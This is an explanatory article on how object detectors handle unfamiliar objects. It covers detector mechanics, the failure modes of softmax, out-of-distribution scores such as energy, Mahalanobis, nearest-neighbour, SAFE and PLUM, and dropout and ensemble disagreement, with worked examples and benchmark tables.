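# Uncertainty quantification for object detectors facing unfamiliar objects

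## How an object detector works and how it fails on unfamiliar objects

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that finds objects in an image and names them. For each object it returns a detection, which consists of a rectangular box, a class such as "car" or "horse", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Driver assistance, robotics, video surveillance and medical imaging use such programs. Developers fix the list of classes before training. PASCAL VOC, a dataset common in research, has 20 classes, including horse, cow, car and person, so a detector trained on it cannot label an object "camel".

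A known class is a category that the detector was trained to detect. An unfamiliar object belongs to none of the known classes. Many papers call such objects "unknown" or "out-of-distribution" (OOD). The second term contrasts them with familiar, or in-distribution, inputs, which come from the same statistical distribution as the training data. Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely an output is to be wrong, or by how much. This is difficult for unfamiliar objects because the estimate usually comes from the same network that was not trained to detect them.

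### From image to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) described a detector that processes an image in two stages, and research on unfamiliar objects still uses it as a baseline. An example input is a street photograph, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, with parked cars, a pedestrian and a stray camel.

The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of learned filters that turns it into a coarse grid of features. Neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart in the image, so the street image becomes a grid of roughly 60 by 40 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers that summarises the patterns around that spot. Both stages of the detector work from this grid.

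The first stage proposes regions. At every cell it considers nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes about 20,000 anchors for the whole street. For each anchor the network outputs an objectness score, meaning the probability that the anchor holds an object and not background, and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit. For an anchor with centre $x_a$ and width $w_a$, two of the four numbers are

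$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a}, \qquad t_w = \log\frac{w}{w_a},$$

where $x$ and $w$ are the centre and width of the proposed box; the vertical pair works the same way. If the anchor is 256 pixels wide and the network outputs $t_x = 0.25$ and $t_w = 0.2$, the box moves 64 pixels to the right and widens to about 313.

Many anchors end up on the same car. The detector removes the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any box that overlaps it by more than a chosen threshold. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones, and Ren and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7. About 2,000 proposals remain, and at test time the top-scoring 300 or so go on to the second stage.

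The ranking of proposals strongly affects detection accuracy. With the second stage held fixed, Ren and colleagues measured a mean average precision (mAP, a summary of how well detections match the annotated objects across all classes) of 55.1% using the 100 top-ranked proposals and 44.6% using 100 proposals drawn at random. An object with a low objectness score may never reach the part of the network that assigns classes.

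The second stage takes the features inside each proposed region and computes a score for every known class, a score for "background", and a refined box. The detector then drops everything below a confidence threshold and removes duplicates again. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detectors facing unfamiliar objects, reports that developers usually pick the threshold that gives the best mAP on familiar test images. The threshold is therefore chosen without considering unfamiliar objects like the camel, even though it also determines whether the detector keeps its boxes around them.

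YOLO detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass, without a separate proposal stage. DETR-type detectors use a transformer, a network built on attention, to output a fixed number of boxes without using anchors and generally without removing duplicates afterward.

### Why training causes the trouble

Faster R-CNN turns its raw class outputs $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

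$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax turns the detector's raw outputs into probabilities that always add up to 1. Suppose the detector's raw outputs for the camel are 5 for horse, 2 for cow, 1 for background and −2 for each of the other 18 classes. The probability for horse is then 0.92. If every raw output were 4 lower, as if the evidence for everything had weakened, the probability for horse would still be 0.92, because softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs.

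Bendale and Boult, who proposed an early remedy for image classifiers, attribute the problem to closed-set training, which forces a network to choose among the known classes. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, likewise point out that a threshold on softmax by construction cannot return "none of the known classes". A detector is a little better off than a classifier because it can fall back on a background class, but it learns "background" only from its training images. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that no dataset can sample the endless variety of things outside the 20 classes. They add that the fallback is weaker still in evaluation, where two-stage detectors use each class probability on its own, without checking whether background scored higher. This is because background can outscore the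 correct class even on known objects.

Detectors whose class scores don't have a shared total can also fail on unfamiliar objects. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, gives each class an independent yes-or-no score, so all of them could be low for a camel. In practice, though, the learned boundary between "horse" and "not horse" extends into regions of feature space that had no training examples, and an object that falls far on the horse side gets a confident "horse". The early YOLO versions compute an objectness score that their developers describe as the probability that a known object is present. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score is high for many unknown objects too, and suggest reading it as "generic objectness".

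The second cause is that training usually treats unlabelled objects as background. Ren and colleagues mark an anchor as positive if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7 (or is the highest for that box), and as negative if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. If a training image contains a camel, which is not one of the 20 annotated classes, the anchors on it count as negative unless a known object overlaps it. Each training step samples 256 anchors from an image, at least half of them negative, and any negative anchors on the camel train the network to give similar regions a low objectness score.

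The camel's resemblance to a horse raises its scores, but its earlier appearances as unlabelled scenery lower them. Which effect is stronger probably varies with the object and the dataset, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that the detector will be cautious. In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) attributes such models' overconfidence on unfamiliar data to standard training, which minimises errors on familiar data and takes no account of other inputs.

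### Four failures with one camel

In the street scene, the detector may mislabel the camel as a horse with confidence 0.93. *The Overlooked Elephant* measured this failure early and was the first paper to set out a test protocol for it. It took detectors trained only on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and ran them on images containing other objects, such as elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches. In the paper's opening examples, Faster R-CNN returned "cow" with confidence 0.96 and "horse" with 0.93, and RetinaNet returned "cow" with 0.77. Standard evaluations had missed the problem because they lump false detections on unfamiliar objects together with those on random background texture.

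To separate the two, Dhamija and colleagues introduced a metric that later papers call wilderness impact. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Let $P_K$ be the precision on known classes alone and $P_{K \cup U}$ the precision once unfamiliar objects join the test. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) writes the metric as

$$WI = \frac{P_K}{P_{K \cup U}} - 1,$$

measured where the detector finds 80% of the known objects. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections on familiar material, 800 of them correct, and then 50 more on unfamiliar objects. Precision falls from 0.80 to 0.76, and the wilderness impact is 50/1,000, or 0.05. The metric is just the number of false detections on unfamiliar objects divided by the number of all other detections, which is the form that *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) uses to test a DETR-type detector.

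*Objects in Semantic Topology* (2021) reports that Faster R-CNN had a wilderness impact of 0.065 and labelled 13,286 unfamiliar objects as known ones at the first stage of a test that adds classes in steps. The count grows with the size of the test set, and wilderness impact grows with the proportion of unfamiliar objects in it, so neither gives the chance that the detector will label a particular unfamiliar object as a known one.

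When a detector mislabels an unfamiliar object, it often assigns the label of a known class that looks similar. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows detectors labelling a goat as a cow, and a giraffe as a cow, a sheep, a dog or a horse.

The detector may also return nothing for the camel, which makes the camel an ignored object. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (Inkawhich, 2024) traces many such omissions to the first stage, where most proposal networks overfit to the known classes, so unfamiliar objects never become confident proposals. The confidence threshold can have the same effect later. If "horse" scores 0.55 on the camel, the detector mislabels the camel at a threshold of 0.5 and ignores it at 0.6.

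Whether failing to report an unfamiliar object is an error depends on what the detector is used for. Dhamija and colleagues define a detector's aim as locating the objects it was trained on and ignoring everything else, so a detector that ignores the camel meets that aim. But it is an error if a car is about to drive through the spot where the camel is standing. Montoya and colleagues therefore count both outcomes as high-risk.

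A third possibility is a box in the wrong place. If the camel is 200 pixels wide, and the box covers its full height but leaves out the 50 pixels of width containing its head and neck, the IoU is 0.75. Many evaluations accept any IoU above 0.5, so this box would pass despite missing a quarter of the animal's width. Localisation error, the difference between the reported box and the object's true extent, can occur whatever the class label. There is some reason to expect more of it on unfamiliar objects. The box term in Ren and colleagues' loss function counts only for positive anchors, so the proposal network learns to fit boxes only to objects from known classes.

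Finally, a detector may draw a box where there is no object, which on a road can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily. In one image in *The Overlooked Elephant*, a detector reported ordinary background as "train" with confidence 0.86. Methods built to find unfamiliar objects can make this worse. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* reports that its method sometimes detects "unknown" objects that are not there, and Liang (2023), in *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection*, adds a training term to keep scores on non-objects low.

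### Kinds of unfamiliarity, kinds of uncertainty

Montoya and colleagues call an unfamiliar object "near" if it looks like a known class and is related to it in meaning, such as a zebra or a fox for a detector that knows horses and dogs, or a bed for one that knows sofas. A fallen ladder would be "far". They found that detectors localise near objects more easily than far ones but also mistake them for known classes more often. A detector is therefore more likely to miss a ladder on the road than a camel, which it may label a horse.

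Semantic shift occurs when a new kind of object appears, whereas under covariate shift the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the input, does not. A detector should still detect a car in heavy snow, but it should report that a camel belongs to none of the known classes. A warning signal that reacts equally to both shifts gives the rest of the system little help in choosing between these responses. Both shifts can also occur at once, as with a camel at night.

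Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. If fog hides all but an animal's legs, the image may not contain enough information to tell a horse from a cow, and more training images would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable training data would reduce it. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, treat false detections on unfamiliar classes as an epistemic problem and try to extract the epistemic uncertainty from the detector. Confidence values alone do not reveal it, because a detector could assign 0.5 to horse and 0.5 to cow for either a horse's legs in fog or a camel in full sun.

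### Scoring the warning signal

Most methods in this field compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, a number meant to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For example, if a higher score means a more familiar object, five detections on familiar objects should rank above five on unfamiliar ones.

| Detections | Scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.80, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

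AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar case scores above a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Five familiar and five unfamiliar detections make 25 pairs. The top three familiar detections score above all five unfamiliar ones, the detection at 0.70 scores above four, and the one at 0.40 scores above three. The familiar detection therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%. Random scores would give about 50%.

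FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar cases that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. With only five familiar detections, 95% means all five, so the threshold has to be 0.40. Two of the five unfamiliar detections also pass, which makes FPR95 40%. A stricter threshold of 0.65 would accept only one unfamiliar detection, but it would also cause a false alarm by flagging a familiar object as unfamiliar.

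One bad case can affect the two metrics very differently. If the weakest familiar detection had scored 0.15 instead of 0.40, AUROC would fall to 80%, while FPR95 would double to 80%.

AUROC and FPR95 are calculated only from detections. A camel that the detector misses has no box or score, so it doesn't affect either metric. Montoya and colleagues found that 59% of the images in one standard test set had no detections.

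### Unfamiliar, wrong or dangerous

Hodge and colleagues write that OOD detection aims to identify anomalous inputs, uncertainty in the model, and unsafe outputs. These aims raise the questions of whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the output is wrong, and whether the situation is dangerous. Evidence that answers one of these questions does not automatically answer the others.

Whether an input is unfamiliar is a separate question from whether the detector's output is correct. A detector trained on daytime images may still find every car on a street at night. It may also miss an ordinary pedestrian in daylight, an error that no test of unfamiliarity would catch. The common benchmark for detectors conflates the two questions. It counts every detection on its unfamiliar images as incorrect and every detection on its familiar test images as correct, even when the detection is a real mistake.

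How dangerous a detection error is depends on things outside the detector's output. Labelling a camel in the middle of the lane "horse" may have no consequence, since a car should stop for either animal. Missing a camel behind a fence is also harmless. If that camel steps onto the road, the detector may still return an empty list, and the car would then get no signal to brake.

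## Scores from a single pass: class confidence and feature distance

Flagging unfamiliar objects takes the least extra computation when the warning signal uses numbers the detector already produces. A single pass through the network produces each detection's raw class outputs, called logits, and the features used to compute them. A formula can turn either into an out-of-distribution (OOD) score without changing the detector.

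Researchers developed most of these formulas for image classifiers, which give one answer per image. Montoya and colleagues applied them to detectors. They let the detector apply its confidence threshold and remove duplicates as usual, then scored each remaining detection. They could test only scores based on class outputs on YOLOv8, because that network has no features that belong to a single detected object.

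### Scores from the class outputs

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$. A low value marks the input as unfamiliar. The paper offers this score as a baseline and warns that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence when viewed in isolation.

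As the camel example showed, softmax ignores the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}.$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$, and $T$ is the temperature, a constant usually set to 1. Large logits give a low energy, which counts as a sign that the object is familiar.

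Suppose a network with two classes produces logits of 10 and 6 for one input and 4 and 0 for another. Both pairs differ by 4, so softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.98 for each input. The energies are about −10.0 and −4.0, so a threshold at −7 would flag only the second input. For the camel, lowering every logit by 4 would raise the energy from about −5.1 to −1.1.

At $T = 1$ the two scores are linked by a short identity:

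$$\log \max_i p_i = E(x) + \max_i z_i.$$

Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, and the two partly cancel in the softmax score. Liu and colleagues show this with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Energy lowered that classifier's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% across six sets of unfamiliar images. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and softmax had the higher AUROC on two sets, textures and house numbers. Energy therefore helped more at the strict threshold used by FPR95 than with the overall ranking.

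Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar data because it raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum. The training loss does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to every logit of an input changes its energy but not the loss. The score works to the extent that trained networks happen to give unfamiliar objects smaller logits. If a camel produces logits as large as a horse's, its energy is just as low.

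### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common kind of network becomes more confident as inputs become less like anything in its training set. These networks are built from linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. They divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

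The proof starts with an input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line must eventually enter one region and stay in it. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, v_k^\top x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest slope $v_k^\top x$ pulls away from the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes whose slopes are 0.3 and 0.1 and whose constants are equal, the gap between the logits is $0.2\alpha$. The probability of the leading class is 0.98 at $\alpha = 20$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$.

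The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided no two classes have identical $v_k$ in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet. Neither changing the softmax temperature nor using energy helps here. When the largest slope is positive, as in the example, the energy falls without limit as the input moves farther out, so the input gets a score that marks it as more and more familiar.

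Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled indefinitely. They therefore tested it on random noise. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1, which takes most of the inputs outside the valid pixel range. When they forced the scaled noise back into that range, the classifier still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the inputs.

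The effect was milder for photographs of other things. The same classifier's confidence averaged 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.74 on indoor scenes. The confidence distributions for the test images and house numbers still overlapped so much that FPR95 was 78%. A camel on a road is probably more like these photographs than like scaled noise. The theorem mainly shows that this architecture does not by itself guarantee low confidence far from the data.

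Hein and colleagues also proved that a different architecture, the radial basis function network, gives low confidence far from its training examples, as one would want. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with the distance to stored training examples. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero, so the classes become about equally likely.

### Distance to familiar features

Distance can also serve as a score for an ordinary network, without rebuilding it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far the features of an input lie from the average features of each known class. Let $f(x)$ be the feature vector, $\mu_c$ the mean feature vector of the training examples in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around their class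 means. The score is the negative Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = -\min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c).$$

The covariance gives a deviation more weight in directions where familiar objects vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the horse mean by 2 in only the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, while the same difference in only the second gives 2²/0.25 = 16.

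The formula assumes that the features of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. If side and front views of cars form separate clusters, the class mean lies between them, and an unfamiliar object that lands in the gap could score as a typical car.

In a test with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the threshold for each score was set to accept 95% of the familiar images. The plain distance flagged 54.5% of the unfamiliar images, and maximum softmax probability flagged 32.5%. Lee, Lee and colleagues raised the result for the distance to 96.4% by slightly altering each input before scoring it and combining the distances from several layers. Features from earlier layers often separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than those from the last layer, which proved important for detectors.

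*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) does without the assumption about clouds. It scales every feature vector to length 1, stores the vectors of the training examples, and uses the distance from a new vector $z^*$ to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

For instance, the feature vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the stored vectors are (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the distances are 0.28, 0.63 and 0.89, and with $k = 2$ the score is −0.63. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a single unusual training example. The method must keep the stored vectors available for search, but according to the paper, modern software can search billions of entries in milliseconds.

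Both distances fail if the network gives a camel nearly the same features as a horse. This is a practical problem for detectors. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) lists an AUROC of only 59%, not far above chance, for the Mahalanobis distance on Faster R-CNN with PASCAL VOC as the familiar data and COCO as the unfamiliar data. The nearest-neighbour score reached 86% in the same comparison. All the detector results below use known classes from PASCAL VOC or BDD100K, a driving dataset, and unfamiliar objects from COCO or OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs.

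### SAFE: a small network trained on disturbed images

Wilson and colleagues suspected that detectors were being scored at the wrong layers. Earlier methods took features from the classification head, near the end of the network. SAFE takes them from the backbone, where the features should preserve more of what distinguishes one input from another. The property that its designers want is called sensitivity, and it is the left half of this condition on a network $f$:

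$$L_1 \lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(x^*) \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x^* \rVert.$$

The lower bound prevents different inputs from having almost identical features, and the upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

SAFE uses four layers of the ResNet-50 backbone, a widely used image network. Wilson and colleagues chose these layers because each has a residual connection and batch normalisation. The residual connection adds a layer's input to later output, so that differences in the input survive. Batch normalisation rescales values using averages from the training data, and tends to produce abnormally large values when the input's statistics differ from those of the training data.

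For every detection, SAFE crops the feature maps of the four layers to the predicted box, pools each crop into a vector and joins the vectors. A small three-layer network then outputs a number between 0 and 1. It needs examples of both familiar and unfamiliar detections to learn from, and SAFE manufactures the second kind by disturbing training images:

$$x^{o} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

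Here $J$ is the detector's loss, and the formula shifts each pixel value by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. The small network learns to distinguish the features of a horse in the original image from those of the same horse in the shifted image. The detector stays frozen, and training needs no real unfamiliar objects.

With PASCAL VOC as the familiar data and OpenImages as the unfamiliar data, SAFE reached an AUROC of 92.3% and an FPR95 of 20.1%, far better than any earlier score in the comparison. With COCO as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 80.3%, below even maximum softmax probability at 83.5%. SAFE's four layers did better than all 60 other convolutional layers combined on OpenImages (92.3% versus 89.9%), but slightly worse on COCO (80.3% versus 81.3%).

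A horse in a perturbed image is still a horse, so the small network learns to recognise unusual image statistics, not new kinds of object. This may explain why its success depends so much on which photographs the unfamiliar objects come from.

### PLUM: ranking a box among similar boxes

Lee, Park and Kang (2026) returned to the Mahalanobis distance in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, but changed where a detector computes it and what it compares the result with. Their method, PLUM, works with a frozen detector in a single pass and trains no extra network.

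PLUM starts from the box whose features the detector uses to classify the object. In Faster R-CNN, this is the proposal from the first stage. PLUM lays a 7 × 7 grid over the box, takes the features at each cell from the last stage of the backbone (res5 in ResNet-50), and averages them into one vector of 2,048 numbers. Averaging removes most of the information about where the object is in the box. PLUM then scales the vector to length 1.

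The class means come from running the detector on its own training images and grouping the detections by predicted class, without using the human labels. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from the data. PLUM therefore blends the estimate $\Sigma_0$ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat{\Sigma} = (1 - \rho)\,\Sigma_0 + \rho \, m I,$$

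where $m$ is the average variance and a standard formula sets the weight $\rho$. The raw score is the negative distance to the nearest class mean. The search covers all the classes, so a giraffe that the detector labels "horse" may turn out to be nearest to "cow".

Small objects and objects cut off by the edge of the image give different features from large, complete ones, even when they belong to known classes. PLUM then sorts boxes into eight groups by size and by whether they touch the image border. There are four sizes, with boundaries at 112, 224 and 448 pixels for the square root of the area. Within each group, PLUM fits a straight line to the raw scores of familiar boxes against the logarithm of their area, and subtracts that line to remove the remaining size effect.

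Finally, PLUM ranks the corrected score $S$ among the scores $r_i$ of $n$ familiar reference boxes from the same group:

$$u = \frac{1 + |\{i : r_i \le S\}|}{n + 1}.$$

If only one of 999 reference boxes has an equal or lower score, $u$ is 0.002. In an example from Lee, Park and Kang, a giraffe that the detector labelled "horse" with confidence 0.96 had this $u$ value, while a real horse had a $u$ of 0.92. A threshold of 0.05 flags the giraffe and limits false alarms to 5% in every group, if the reference boxes and the new familiar boxes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

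A made-up example shows why the groups matter. Suppose familiar small boxes have distances around 10 and familiar large boxes have distances around 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar objects are 2 units farther out in both groups. A single threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar boxes would be 11.3. It would reject 10% of the small familiar boxes and almost none of the large unfamiliar ones, whose distances are around 2. Comparing each box only with boxes of its own size raises the AUROC from 71% to 92% using the same features.

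### What the comparison found

Lee, Park and Kang computed the scores on the same Faster R-CNN detections. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95, both in percent. Of the methods shown, only VOS retrains the detector, using artificial unfamiliar examples.

| Score | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 83.20 / 72.04 | 81.44 / 74.57 | 75.85 / 80.77 | 77.10 / 79.04 |
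| Energy | 83.55 / 57.40 | 82.64 / 59.70 | 77.47 / 60.03 | 79.23 / 55.95 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.98 / 96.88 | 55.40 / 97.56 | 88.09 / 56.97 | 87.06 / 59.45 |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.74 / 60.28 | 81.98 / 60.76 | 90.11 / 42.53 | 90.83 / 39.41 |
| SAFE | 78.61 / 51.07 | 90.71 / 24.04 | 92.02 / 23.85 | 95.28 / 13.95 |
| VOS | 89.61 / 46.35 | 85.70 / 54.44 | 86.50 / 45.88 | 88.73 / 37.00 |
| PLUM | 91.46 / 44.16 | 94.50 / 29.25 | 95.07 / 24.35 | 97.51 / 13.87 |

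PLUM has the highest AUROC in every column, 1.9 to 3.8 points above the next method, but SAFE has a lower FPR95 than PLUM in two columns. The comparison leaves out methods that use large pretrained vision-language models, and the figures are the PLUM team's own. A check on boxes of empty background showed that part of PLUM's lead on OpenImages comes from the images rather than the objects.

Most of the gain on PASCAL VOC comes from ranking boxes within size groups. With the same res5 distance, a single comparison for all boxes gave an average AUROC of 74.2% over the two unfamiliar datasets, and ranking raised it to 91.8%. Ranking does not change the order of boxes within a group, so this increase comes entirely from pairs of boxes in different groups. Border contact did not raise the AUROC further, and the fitted line brought it to 93.0%. On BDD100K, the single comparison already reached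 94.4%, and the full method only raised it to 96.3%.

On BDD100K, grouping boxes by border contact as well as size kept false alarms from concentrating in one group. With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, grouping by size alone left one group with 36.2% of its familiar boxes flagged. Adding border contact reduced the worst group's rate to 5.3%.

This evenness can reduce accuracy somewhat. When Lee, Park and Kang applied PLUM to Deformable DETR, a DETR-type detector, its AUROC on BDD100K was 94.4%, against 95.8% for a single comparison. Only 2.7% of the familiar detections there touched the image border, compared with about a third of the unfamiliar ones. Touching the border was therefore itself a sign that an object was unfamiliar, but the grouping discards this information. The difference probably reflects how the test photographs were framed, so losing this information may matter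 less on a road than on the benchmark.

The choice of layer had an even larger effect. With the same ranking on PASCAL VOC, the average AUROC rose from 86.8% at res2, an early backbone stage, to 93.0% at res5, then fell to 60.2% at fc1, the first layer of the part that classifies boxes. Lee, Park and Kang attribute the drop to the later layers serving only to separate the known classes, which doesn't require keeping whatever distinguishes a camel from a horse. This would also explain the poor Mahalanobis results in the table, which use features from the box-classifying part of the detector. In Deformable DETR, the AUROC of the distance fell from 92.9% in the backbone to 48.8% in the decoder, slightly worse than guessing.

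Scores based on backbone features are also less affected by badly placed boxes. When Lee, Park and Kang shifted the boxes at random until they overlapped the originals with an average IoU of 0.64, PLUM lost at most 0.6 points of AUROC, while the Mahalanobis score on later features lost between 8 and 16 points. Small boxes, such as an animal far down the road would produce, remained difficult. With COCO as the unfamiliar data, PLUM's AUROC on PASCAL VOC was 84.8% for the smallest boxes away from the border and 94.2% for boxes two sizes up.

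A method with an AUROC above 90% can still raise many false alarms. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar detections, PLUM would flag about 860 of the 17,155 familiar detections in the PASCAL VOC test and about 680 of the 1,216 unfamiliar ones from COCO. On BDD100K, which has far more familiar detections, it would flag about 10,300 familiar detections and 1,800 unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar objects are likely to be even rarer on a real road.

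The remaining misses include objects that closely resemble a known class. PLUM caught some large zebras that a single threshold had accepted, but one zebra that looked much like a horse passed both tests. Its features were so close to the horse mean that it ranked as an ordinary familiar box, even among boxes of its own size.

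## Disagreement between models: dropout, ensembles and epistemic uncertainty

Methods based on disagreement collect several predictions for the same object and use their spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They treat a wide spread as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. For example, a second network trained on the same images from a different random start might have produced less horse-like features for the zebra that PLUM missed.

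A deep ensemble runs several networks, trained separately from different random starts, on every image. Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2015 to leave it on, so that each pass uses a different selection of units and gives a slightly different prediction.

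Both methods approximate an average over all the network weights $W$ that the training data $T$ leave plausible:

$$p(y \mid x, T) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid T)\, dW \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} p^{(s)}.$$

Here $p^{(s)}$ is the list of class probabilities from pass or network $s$. We can't compute the integral exactly for a large network, so we approximate it with a few dozen passes or a handful of networks. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found on several image-classification tasks that the quality of this approximation mattered at least as much as the formula used to measure uncertainty.

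### Splitting the entropy

The usual formula is based on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. If $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction, its entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} H(p^{(s)}) + I.$$

The first part is the mean entropy of the individual predictions, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information between the class label and the weights. It estimates epistemic uncertainty and is 0 when all the predictions are the same. Three cases show how $I$ behaves with two classes, horse and cow, and entropy in nats (natural-logarithm units).

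| Predictions of the members (horse/cow) | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first row fits the horse's legs in fog, where every member is uncertain because the image is ambiguous. In the second row, each member is confident but the members disagree, which is the result one would hope for with a camel. Total entropy is the same in both rows, so only mutual information distinguishes them.

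The third row could also describe a camel. If every member assigns 99% probability to horse, the mutual information is 0, as it would be for a real horse. This is a realistic risk because the members share their training images, class list and usually their architecture, so whatever leads one to classify a camel as a horse may well affect them all.

Mutual information also leaves out which classes the members disagree about. A split between horse and cow hardly matters to a car, while a split between pedestrian and background matters a great deal. Toure and Stephens therefore give each class its own share,

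$$C_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\bar{p}_k},$$

where the variance is taken over the passes. The shares add up to roughly the mutual information. In the second row of the table each class gets 0.24, for a total of 0.48 instead of 0.637, so the approximation runs low when disagreement is strong. In a test on grading diabetic eye disease, Toure and Stephens used the shares of the serious grades to decide which images to refer to a doctor. This lowered their measure of missed serious cases by 34.7% compared with using mutual information.

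### Dropout sampling on a detector

A detector returns a different list of boxes on every pass, so class scores can be compared only after a rule has grouped the boxes that belong to the same object. A classifier's passes are easy to average because it gives one answer per image.

Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) were the first to apply dropout sampling to object detection, in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*. They used SSD, a one-stage detector, and left its two dropout layers on at test time. In their example image, a single pass gave 9 boxes and 42 passes gave 393. They grouped boxes with an IoU of at least 0.95, which reduced the 393 boxes to 29 groups. Then they averaged the class scores in each group and rejected the group if the entropy of the average was above a threshold. This is the total entropy, so the test rejects ambiguous objects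 as well as those on which the passes disagree.

The main experiment used 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes containing 182 kinds of object, 100 of them unfamiliar to a detector trained on COCO. An open-set error was a group of boxes that covered an unfamiliar object, had a known label and passed the entropy test. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measured performance on the known objects.

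| Detector | F1 | Open-set errors |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| One pass with entropy test | 0.227 | 12,638 |
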